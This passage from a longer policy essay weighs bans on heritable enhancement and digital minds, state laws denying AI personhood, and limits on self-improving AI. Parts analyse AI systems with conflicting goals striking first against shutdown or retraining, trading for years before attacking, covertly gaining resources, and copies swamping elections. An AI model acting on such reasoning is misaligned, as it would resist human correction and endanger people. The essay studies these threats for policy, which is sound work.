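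Morphological freedom adds little to the case for heritable enhancement, which depends on the parents' claims and the child's welfare. A woman who altered the genes in her own eggs might say that she was only modifying her body, and Sandberg's argument would cover her if the effects stopped with her. But her purpose would be to change a child who could not consent. Transhumanists usually defend such choices with a separate claim, which Bostrom calls reproductive freedom, that parents should normally decide which technologies to use when having children. He accepts that society may override parents to protect a future child from harmful changes.

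Morphological freedom adds no argument on behalf of the possible child, because a right to be left alone needs someone to hold it. If the law forbids the alteration and the parents have an unaltered child instead, there is no enhanced person whose body anyone has interfered with. Some philosophers would regret that a good life never happened, but that is different from claiming that someone's rights were violated.

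Once born, an enhanced child has a body, and as an adult will have the same right as anyone else to keep it as it is. Sandberg also demands protection against discrimination, which would count against denying enhanced people full legal status. A government could therefore consistently forbid people to make enhanced children and give full rights to any who were born anyway.

Some philosophers oppose heritable enhancement for the child's sake. Hans Jonas feared that it would give the living power over defenceless descendants. Bostrom replied that the descendants would have better technology than ours and could undo any change they disliked. But a change that shapes a brain from before birth may be impossible to undo in an adult. Bostrom's reply to Jürgen Habermas is better. Habermas worried that people might feel less free if they knew someone had designed them. Bostrom answered that a person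 whose parents chose her genes has as much choice about her life as a person who got the same genes by chance.

Sandberg made a related point about children's supposed right to be born with an unmodified genome, an idea he attributes to a UNESCO declaration. He argued that fetal surgery to correct a defect changes the future person far more than any genetic modification possible in 2001 could. If the surgery is acceptable because it helps the child, opponents of a helpful genetic change need a further objection, such as that the change would also pass to descendants whom nobody can examine.

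### A treaty to preserve the human species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi drafted the clearest proposal for a defensive prohibition on enhanced humans, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. States that joined would have to take all reasonable steps, including criminal laws, to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately given an inheritable genetic change. States could not opt out of particular articles, and the draft made no exception for preventing disease.

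The draft wouldn't stop adults from changing their own muscles or memories, as long as they didn't pass the changes on to their children. It bans creating people who would be born altered, and a government could sign it while accepting everything in Sandberg's basic case for morphological freedom.

Annas and colleagues wanted people who favoured such procedures to bear the burden of proof, and they thought the only way to do this was to outlaw the procedures first. In their view, only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide to alter the species. They also argued that the danger to women and children was enough to justify the treaty. Animal cloning led to a successful pregnancy only 3% to 5% of the time, and about a third of the resulting offspring died shortly before or after birth. These risks were an excellent reason not to attempt human cloning in 2002, but that reason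 would no longer apply if the procedure became safe.

"Protecting the Endangered Human" predicted that successful modification would produce a new species or subspecies, the posthumans, who would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". It warned that ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first. The paper argued that this "predictable potential for genocide" made species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

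In half of this prediction, ordinary humans do the killing. The draft's preamble also mentions a concern that modified people would be treated unequally or lose their human rights. A ban would prevent this mistreatment by preventing posthumans from existing. It may be kinder not to bring a child into a world that will persecute it, but as a general policy this would let prejudiced people decide who may be born. Decent governments respond to attacks on an existing group by restraining the attackers.

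Bostrom replies to the other half that some group might always decide to enslave or slaughter another, and that modern societies use laws and institutions to prevent this. These work even though people's abilities are very unequal. The tallest 90% of the population could, in principle, get together and kill the shortest 10%, but they don't. He also doubts that people would split into two separate groups, since they would have many modifications to different degrees and would overlap with those who had none. A person with one altered gene could normally still have children with anyone else, so a separate species would probably not appear quickly.

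Height is an easy case because tall people are only slightly more powerful than short people and would gain nothing by massacring them. Institutions might not restrain a group that could outthink every police force and live without anyone else's labour.

### Do equal rights depend on equal abilities?

Fuller (2016), in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*, gives the best reason to take that possibility seriously. Transhumanists often present morphological freedom as an extension of the rights John Locke defended in the seventeenth century. On Fuller's reading, Locke assumed that people had different talents but that their strengths and weaknesses balanced out, making everyone by nature about equally powerful and equally vulnerable. Because they needed each other equally, they all had a reason to accept a social contract. This rough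 equality is an empirical assumption, and enhancement could make it false.

If Fuller is right, enhanced people might have less reason to respect the rights of others. But mutual need can't be the only basis for rights, because infants and people with very severe disabilities have rights without being able to threaten or bargain. The treaty would also be a poor way to preserve a balance of power, because it would forbid parents to remove a gene for a fatal disease but allow a rich adult to buy any non-inheritable enhancement.

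Fuller asks how a society of very different beings would share its resources and political power, but he doesn't call for a ban. A human brain uses much less energy than a computer simulating one. But a thousand simulated people on one computer might need no more resources than one living person, and they might gradually acquire each other's memories. He suggests, somewhat playfully, that such people might have to pool their votes, just as the British music charts counted 100 streams as one download.

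Fuller's history also contains an argument against kind-based rules. Before Locke, a noble and a serf who had each committed murder were typically treated differently because of their rank. Locke tied responsibility to what an individual had done. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill defended this principle against reformers who labelled whole sections of society "potentially criminal" as an excuse to interfere with them. Banning enhanced people because some might become violent would repeat the reformers' mistake, unless each one posed so great a danger that nobody could wait for evidence about individuals.

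The political theorist Francis Fukuyama believed that liberal democracy depends on the idea that all humans share a special dignity. As Bostrom interprets him, he worried that new kinds of enhanced person might cause infants, disabled people or the unenhanced to lose some of their moral status. Bostrom answered that dignity can mean either moral status, which is a right to basic respect, or excellence of character, which people have in very different degrees. He thought posthumans could have both. He also saw no evidence that moral status is in limited supply, since Western societies extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people without anyone else having to lose it.

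This shows that ordinary people needn't lose their status, but it leaves open whether posthumans would deserve a higher one. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that personhood has a threshold. Once a being has the necessary capacities, such as the ability to act on moral reasons, having more of them doesn't raise its status. Most people already think of each other this way, and don't believe a genius has a greater right to life than anyone else. If Buchanan is right, posthumans would have the same moral status as other people, and any who treated ordinary humans as inferior would be wrong.

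A critic could reply that a mouse can't imagine what gives people a higher moral status than mice, so there might be another threshold above us that we can't imagine either. This is hard to rule out, and people might reasonably decline to create beings whose interests would outweigh their own. But they would be acting out of self-interest, which wouldn't show that such beings were dangerous.

### The law on heritable genome editing

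Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or early embryos, so that later generations can inherit the change. *Heritable human genome editing* uses the example of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease caused by a defective gene. Doctors can give a patient's nerve cells a working copy of the gene, which the patient's children will not inherit. Replacing the defective gene in sperm before fertilisation would be heritable editing.

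The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, treats these two cases differently. Article 13, as quoted in *germline engineering and human rights*, permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. It therefore forbids heritable editing even to prevent a lethal disease. The treaty's explanatory notes warn that misuse could endanger "not only the individual but the species itself", so the article is partly a defensive prohibition. The treaty binds only the states that ratified it.

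Attempts at a worldwide ban have gone badly, even for cloning. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning at the United Nations, but a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*. In February 2005 the same committee narrowly backed a declaration against cloning instead, but McCook notes in *UN bans reproductive cloning* that the declaration was not legally binding.

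National lawmakers have had trouble defining what they want to forbid. British lawmakers, according to Annas and colleagues, assumed that their rules on embryos covered clones. In November 2001 a court disagreed, because the law defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning doesn't involve. Parliament passed a new law within about two weeks, and a higher court later decided that the old one had covered clones. Spain and two Australian states banned procedures that produce genetically identical people, but a clone usually gets a little of its DNA from the woman who supplied the egg, so it isn't quite identical. The term "radically enhanced human" would be much harder to define than a single laboratory procedure.

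In 2002 nobody had been born after either procedure. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison for breaking the rules, but the twins did not lose any rights as a result.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. These groups exist to promote genetic treatments for patients, so hostility to genetic technology can't explain their position. Their call did not bind any government, and in 2026 there is still no worldwide treaty against heritable editing, so what a clinic may do depends on where it is. In the United States, Congress has relied since 2015 on a clause in its spending bills that prevents the drug regulator from considering applications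 to try it.

A fixed-term moratorium is easier to defend than the permanent treaty that Annas and colleagues drafted, because its supporters have to make their case again when it expires. In 2002, the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a similar approach to cloning, with a legal ban and a scientific review within five years. Lawmakers would reconsider the ban only if the review found cloning likely to be safe and effective and a broad national debate suggested that they should.

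Such conditions suit a rule meant mainly to protect children from a risky procedure. If heritable editing became safe, this reason for banning it would no longer apply. Anyone who still wanted to ban it would have to defend the prediction of war between humans and posthumans, or a moral view about what sort of children people ought to have.

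## Should digital minds be refused existence or legal standing in advance?

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights or duties, so companies qualify as well as people. No court has yet recognised an artificial intelligence as a legal person, but Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four American states that already prohibit such recognition. These laws are status exclusions, because they deny AI legal personhood but still allow the software to run.

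There are good reasons to deny digital minds votes and limited liability for now. The case for denying them every right in advance is weaker, and the case for laws that declare them incapable of consciousness is the weakest.

### How artificial intelligence joined rivers and elephants

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", but does not change the legal status of companies and cities. The governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, according to LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022). *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in any state. Representative Tammy Nichols, who proposed it, warned the Idaho House in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. An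 Associated Press story in East Idaho News, *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, says she aimed to stop campaigners from protecting animals and natural places by getting them some of the rights of a person.

North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. One of the Utah sponsor's reasons was a New York case in which lawyers sought to free an elephant named Happy. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that environmental groups opposed his bill because they thought legal personhood might help get water to the Great Salt Lake. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists eleven kinds of thing that cannot be legal persons, starting with artificial intelligence and including land, weather, plants and astronomical objects.

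Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) ends its list with any other living thing that isn't a human being, and defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*. The drafters were probably thinking of animals such as elephants, but taken literally, the wording would also exclude a synthetic organism as intelligent as we are and any enhanced descendants of today's Utahns who had become a separate species.

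Since 2025, many new bills have dealt only with AI. In Tennessee, two Republicans proposed a bill under which AI, algorithms and machines would not count as "persons", "life" or "natural persons", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The summary of the final version in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* mentions only "person" as used in the state code. The bill passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, and became law on 28 April 2026.

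Published counts differ. In June 2026, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review) counted at least nine states with such laws or bills, but listed Tennessee's as pending when it was already law. In September, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers) counted twelve states since 2022 and correctly included Tennessee among the four that had enacted a ban.

| State | Measure | Position in autumn 2026 |
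|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | Law since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Exclusion law | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | HB 249 | Law since May 2024, under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | HB 849 / SB 837 | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House 94 to 2, then stalled |
| Missouri | HB 1746 and a Senate bill | Committee hearings, not enacted |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Introduced, not enacted |
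| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Not enacted |
| Washington and South Carolina | Bills using Utah's list | Not enacted |
| Kentucky | Planned bill | Announced in September 2026 |

LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action on the Oklahoma bill after 21 April. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that by June the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, was talking about new versions of some of his ideas.

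### What Ohio's bill would do to an upload

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further than the four existing laws. It would declare all AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state", and no AI could "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". An AI also could not marry, own anything or serve as a company director. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* describes a bill with nearly the same terms.

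The Ohio bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike thinking, such as learning or problem solving, and produce outputs by computation. An upload would fit that definition. Suppose a company scans an Ohio woman's brain and runs the upload after she dies. The upload remembers her childhood and says she is the same person. Under the bill, she would be nonsentient, she would not be legally married to her husband, and anything she earned would belong to whoever was responsible for running her. Ohio could change the law before anyone makes an upload, but she would have no legal standing to ask for that herself.

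Denying that AI systems are sentient limits later legislation more than denying them personhood does. Dogs aren't persons in Utah, but the state can still punish people for cruelty to them because people accept that dogs suffer. Utah could pass a similar law for AI systems if it ever had reason to. Ohio would first have to repeal its declaration that AI systems aren't sentient, because a law against making machines suffer would be pointless while state law held that they couldn't suffer.

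### What would change in court?

A ban would change very little at once, because AI systems have no rights under existing law. AI Frontiers explains that the main effect is on judges, who develop much of American law case by case and might otherwise one day recognise an AI as a person. Utah's ban binds courts, city councils, some state agencies and the Legislature. The Legislature can repeal its own statute, so in practice the ban mainly constrains judges. Even if the upload's lawyer fully persuaded a Utah judge, the judge would still have to rule against the upload.

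The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), the group behind the elephant case, sued to overturn Utah's law in January 2025. It argued that the law takes away a power the state constitution gives to judges. The State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of harm that entitles someone to sue. Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, explains that the group is not asking the court to decide whether any animal has rights. The case was still pending in mid-2026. A win for the group would restore judges' discretion without giving any AI a right.

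### Why legislators want these laws

Some sponsors give religious reasons. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett appeals to *imago Dei*, the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God, and says that AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". Maynard says in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that people's rights come from their Creator and that machines must never rise to the status of those they serve.

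The argument from *imago Dei* would be a reason to exclude AI even if it were harmless, so it isn't a defensive argument. It also proves less than the sponsors need, because it may show that a machine has no natural rights, but not that a court should never let one sign a contract. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, objects that Idaho and Utah treat companies as persons although no company is human. A sponsor could answer that companies are groups of humans. But Hoel and Aguirre mention that tradition credits the idea of a fictional person to Pope Innocent IV's 1250 commentary on Church law. On this view, a monastery had no soul but still had certain rights, which differed in kind from a human being's.

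Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on religion. They argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. If so, an exclusion law is harmless but unnecessary, except to stop judges from mistakenly treating machines as rights holders.

Other sponsors are responding to things that have already happened. The Tennessee sponsors pointed to companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives and to people who had tried to run chatbots for public office. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that Senator Mike Moon of Missouri had tried an AI companion and complained that it never told him he was wrong. A law against AI personhood wouldn't make chatbots more willing to disagree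 with their users.

The most common practical reason for denying AI legal personhood is liability. Maynard, who thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer, said that if AI had personhood, the maker of a self-driving car might blame the car for a crash (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). The concern is bipartisan. Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, wants a Kentucky law that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

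### Could companies hide behind their machines?

Someone hurt by a machine can try to sue the company that made it or used it. If the machine were a legal person with its own small bank account, the company might tell the victim to sue the machine instead. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) describes how a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm wouldn't take in its own name, and then let it fail.

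Requiring each AI entity to hold some money might not ensure that victims are compensated, according to an analysis by Claudio Zucca whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among a great many of them. Suppose a delivery firm puts each of its 1,000 robots into a separate entity holding $50,000 (the numbers are invented). If one robot causes a crash that costs $2 million, the victims can collect $50,000, or 2.5% of their losses. If the firm had kept the robots and the same $50 million in a single company, it could have paid the victims in full.

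Pooling the money doesn't help much with a fault that all the robots share. If they all run on the same model, one defect could cause 1,000 crashes in the same week. The losses would be $2 billion, and the pool would still hold $50 million. Zucca argues that the model's developer must bear nearly all the loss that the users can't pay, or it will take too little care. He also warns against copying the 99.5% solvency rule from insurance, which roughly means holding enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A developer might get no reward under such a rule for preventing a disaster expected once in 300 years.

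Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work if the law added up the liabilities of all entities under common control and made developers hold enough capital to pay for their defects. Until a legislature passes such rules, refusing AI entities limited liability is the safer choice.

The sponsors' bills only partly deal with this. Ohio's bill would make the owner or user responsible for harm and allow claims against developers for defects. But a parent company would keep much of its protection unless the victim could show, for example, that it had deliberately underfunded a subsidiary. That could be hard to prove if the legal minimum was $50,000. The law professor Michael Froomkin, quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, thinks it would help victims more to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since the liability rules for each are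 very different.

California has taken a more direct approach with a law that, as Kalantry describes it, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The law addresses Maynard's worry about self-driving cars without settling what an AI is or could become.

### Could machines own too much?

Property is a separate problem, because a digital mind would not need to retire or leave its savings to anyone, and Bostrom's argument about efficient competitors suggests that it might gradually acquire a large share of the world's wealth. Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that successful corporations with no humans behind them could lobby politicians and sue people. Denying digital minds legal standing would slow this, though a sufficiently powerful AI might take control of resources without a legal right to them, or persuade a human to own things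 on its behalf.

Supporters of exclusion also fear that a few business rights would lead to many more. Companies provide some precedent. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) notes that American companies originally had only the powers listed in their charters but can now claim free speech and freedom of religion. Since AI systems can produce speech at almost no cost, Brakel expects that a similar right to free speech would let them flood public debate and challenge even modest rules, such as a duty to label AI-generated content.

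Existing exclusion laws may not prevent this, because they don't address whether software can run a company that is itself a legal person. Delaware is considering a bill that would allow such companies. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an "Artificial Intelligence Company" could own property, sign contracts and go to court with no human directors or staff. A person or another company would supply its capital and have limited liability, with a few exceptions such as fraud. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. The Act would expire after 36 months unless extended. Idaho could still deny that AI is a person while dealing with AI-run companies from Delaware. Ohio's and Missouri's bills would at least stop an AI from holding office in a company.

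### How copies could win an election

Giving every adult an equal vote works only because no human can produce 200,000 like-minded adults before the next election. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have written that rules made for humans could work badly for digital minds that can copy themselves. The following example applies their concern to voting, using invented numbers.

Suppose a state's 4 million human voters split 52% to 48%, a margin of 160,000 votes. A digital mind on the losing side copies herself, and she and all her copies do the same in each later round. After 18 rounds there are 2^18, or 262,144, of her, more than enough to reverse the result. After 22 rounds there are about 4.2 million, more than the number of human voters. At $100 to run each copy until polling day, the 160,000 or so she needs would cost about $16 million. Every copy may sincerely share the original's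 opinion, so this requires no fraud, but whoever could afford the most computers would win the election.

The state could make all copies of one mind share a single vote. That removes the incentive to copy for political gain, but copies that lead separate lives for 50 years will become different people, each with about a 262,000th of a vote. The state could instead make copies wait 18 years to vote, as children do, but a patient faction could start copying earlier. Or it could limit copying itself, which would need constant enforcement and would restrict something close to having children.

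For now it is much simpler not to let digital minds vote, but this doesn't require denying them all other rights. A seven-year-old can own a house and be the plaintiff in a lawsuit, but can't vote. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue more generally that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide and recombine to solve particular problems. The forum post *Personhood for digital minds is good* applies this by proposing market rights and liability for digital minds while leaving votes for later.

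### Could rights for AI make people safer?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think some rights would protect humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they imagine AI systems that can make long-term plans and whose goals conflict with ours. People would want to switch such systems off or retrain them, and the systems would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace to war. Here is a version with invented payoffs, the humans' first:

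| | AI holds back | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it does attack, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein want to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the basic rights that companies have to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. An AI with these rights could work for people and rely on being paid, but a war would end this trade. Suppose the trade is worth 0.2 a year to each side, and each side values each year's trade 5% less than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, so lasting peace is worth 3 + 4 = 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack.

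They think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent war. Such a right creates no trade for either side to lose. Their argument is therefore about human safety and would apply even if no AI were conscious. It does need several assumptions:

- The AI has fairly stable goals and responds to incentives.
- Each side can badly hurt the other, but neither can win cheaply.
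- Each has something that the other will want to buy for a long time.
- Courts will enforce the AI's rights against humans, and the AI believes that they will.

The third assumption could fail as AI improves. If AI could do everything more cheaply than people, trade with humans might be worth only 0.05 a year to it, or 1 in total. Peace would then be worth 4 to the AI and a surprise attack 5. Humans might still own land or power stations that the AI wanted, but it could take those in a war.

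Even when trade is valuable, rights don't guarantee peace. In the example, an AI that expects an attack still gets a payoff of 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back. Holding back is the better choice only if the AI thinks the chance that humans will also hold back is more than one in three. A court's promise might raise that chance, but a long record of humans keeping their word would probably raise it more.

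The model also has only two sides. In reality there might be thousands of AI systems, and one of them could attack while the others traded peacefully.

The hardest problem is that property gives an AI the means to fight. If an attack now had a payoff of 5, but ten years of successful trade would let the AI buy enough computers and allies to raise that payoff to 8, it would do better to trade for ten years and then attack. So the main arguments for and against giving AI systems property both depend on whether their gains from trade would grow faster than their gains from war, which is unknown.

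Salib and Goldstein have shown that total exclusion could reduce safety, which few of the bills' sponsors seem to have considered. The two scholars haven't shown that giving AIs rights would work on real systems. Brakel points out that nobody knows whether taking money from an AI would deter it as a fine deters a person. Delaware's experiment would be a poor test, because the profits of an AI-run company would presumably belong to whoever owned it, leaving the AI with little to lose. A better test would let an AI keep a small, capped amount of money in its own account.

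### Metzinger's moratorium

All the measures so far let digital minds exist. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger instead called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" producing conscious experience in artificial systems (synthetic phenomenology).

Metzinger wanted the ban for the machines' sake. He feared that people might create a huge amount of suffering without noticing, because software is easy to copy and nobody knows how to recognise pain in it. A million copies of one miserable program could be a million miserable minds. He suggested that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has bad states in that model that it wants to escape, and cannot see that the model is only a model, so that it experiences the pain as its own.

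These conditions could eventually narrow the ban. If engineers learned to build a conscious system that reliably lacked one of them, it could not suffer on Metzinger's account, and there would be less reason to forbid it. He wanted further research to refine the moratorium, and accepted that it might end before 2050 or continue afterwards.

It is hard to define which research to ban. A ban on knowingly risking the creation of a conscious system would not cover a laboratory that doesn't believe its system could be conscious. If the ban also covered laboratories that ought to have known, it might cover much of the AI industry, because no accepted test could show that their systems aren't conscious. It would certainly cover uploading, since the purpose of an upload is to continue a conscious life. A dying person who hoped to be uploaded might reasonably object that the risk of suffering was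 theirs to take.

Under the earlier formula for error costs, someone who sees no loss in failing to create a happy mind, and who ignores the costs to people already alive, will support the ban however small the risk of misery. But the same reasoning would forbid having children. Metzinger's position is easier to defend for AI than for children, because parents have good evidence that most people find their lives worth living and there is no such evidence about machines. A ban with an end date allows time to look for some.

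### How likely do researchers think conscious AI is?

Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. They asked how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. These were the median answers:

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
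| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The Regulatory Review attributes a range of 25% to 30% within a decade to the researchers, but the higher figure is the public's.

Publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness, so these numbers are better evidence of how unsettled the question is than of the true odds. They still count against Ohio's declaration, since the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that such systems would never exist. They matter less for laws like Utah's, which deny personhood without making any claim about what AI can feel. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, wants such laws to expire or come up for review as the science changes.

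Both groups in the survey disagreed among themselves about whether anyone should create such systems and what protections they should have. More people supported protecting the systems' welfare than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. People are less divided about legal standing. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said humans should always treat AI as a tool under their control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

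### The same ban for opposite reasons

Hoel and Aguirre also want developers to avoid conscious AI, but mainly to protect people. They argue that almost any rights for AI would lead step by step to a "rights monster" that takes power away from humans. They recommend, among other things, building "qualiaphobic" neural networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. An engineer who followed this advice might build much the same machine as one who followed Metzinger, whose concern is the harm people might do to conscious machines.

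The two motives lead to different rules in other cases. Metzinger's argument gives no reason to stop a very powerful AI that feels nothing. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, describes a superintelligence ban that would forbid such a system because of what it could do, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. A small program that could feel nothing but pain would threaten nobody, but Metzinger would have the strongest possible reason to forbid it.

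People who support the ban for different reasons would also need different evidence before lifting it. Proof that conscious machines would be obedient might satisfy people who fear an uprising, but it wouldn't satisfy Metzinger, because an obedient mind can still suffer. Ohio's bill would make his kind of ban impossible to justify in law, because if no AI can be conscious for any legal purpose, then legally no research can risk making one conscious.

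The purpose of a ban on digital minds matters most if somebody breaks it. Suppose inspectors find a conscious program running in a secret laboratory, and it seems to be enjoying itself. If the ban was meant to protect humans, the inspectors might delete the program at once, but if it was meant to prevent suffering, the program's apparent happiness would be a reason to leave it running.

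## Can a rule against self-modifying agents tell dangerous change from ordinary growth?

Even if the inspectors left the program in that secret laboratory running, they would have reason to come back. Any approval would cover only the version they inspected, and a self-modifying agent that is harmless today may be dangerous next month.

Small risks also add up. Suppose an upload edits itself once a day, and each edit has a one in a thousand chance (an invented figure) of making it dangerous. After 1,000 edits, or a little under three years, the chance that none has made it dangerous is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This treats the edits as independent, which probably overstates the risk, since an upload that liked its present values would avoid edits likely to change them. Repeated inspections would help if they could keep up. But if an inspection takes 30 days and the agent changes every ten,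 the version inspectors approve will always be three versions out of date.

### What counts as changing yourself?

A complete ban on self-modification would cover much of ordinary life. Learning alters the connections between brain cells, and an antidepressant can alter what a person wants to do. In an AI system, retraining changes the weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. But an AI agent that leaves itself notes will also act differently later, even though its weights stay the same. A ban on editing one's own code would miss those notes. Widening the ban to anything that changes one's future behaviour would bring in ordinary activities such as reading a book.

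A rule against self-modification might also fail to cover an AI that trains its successor, the case that worries lawmakers most, because that AI may not change anything in itself. A rule broad enough to cover anyone who shapes a new and different mind would also cover parents and teachers.

A lawmaker could try to distinguish dangerous change from ordinary growth by how fast the change happens, whether it alters the agent's goals, or whether an inspector can check the result. The table shows the result of applying each test literally to a university student, an upload who deletes a painful memory, and an AI that trains its successor.

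| Test | Student | Upload | AI with a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the change slow? | Passes | Fails if the deletion is instant | Depends on the gap between generations |
| Do the goals stay the same? | Fails if she finds a new vocation | Depends on what the memory supported | Passes, unless the successor's goals count |
| Can an inspector check the change? | Fails, since nobody can read her brain | Passes if a record of the edit is enough | Fails at present |

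### Slowing down AI that builds AI

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company reports that AI writes 80% of its code, and that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Progress may not have grown as much as code output.

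Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. In the full version, AI would create its successors almost entirely on its own, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November 2026 that current AI couldn't do this but might soon be able to, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that his company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement.

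Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal speed limit to prevent the full version of AI self-improvement, but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic, his company, now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Safety work is exempt from this wait. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would stop the self-improvement loop from accelerating and give people time to study each model.

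To see when such a wait matters, suppose that only the newest model can build the next one. Each generation then takes the training time plus the wait. The training times here are invented.

| Training time | Generations a year, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

The waiting period has the most effect when training becomes very fast, which is also when people would most need the time. But it limits the number of steps, not their size, so one large step could still produce something dangerous. An older model that has completed its waiting period could also continue the research during a newer model's wait. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said they would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams'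 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Speed is a poorer test for an upload. She might delete the memory of a car accident in a second and harm no one. If she ran a thousand times faster than a brain, she could live through ten years of ordinary learning in under four days, and a limit set in calendar time would forbid it. If officials used her subjective time instead, she would pass, but her human neighbours would have under four days to get used to a different person. An agent could also become dangerous slowly enough to stay within the limit. Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its strong inhibition against rapid gains in intelligence, would have the same weakness.

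### Would a rule about goals work better?

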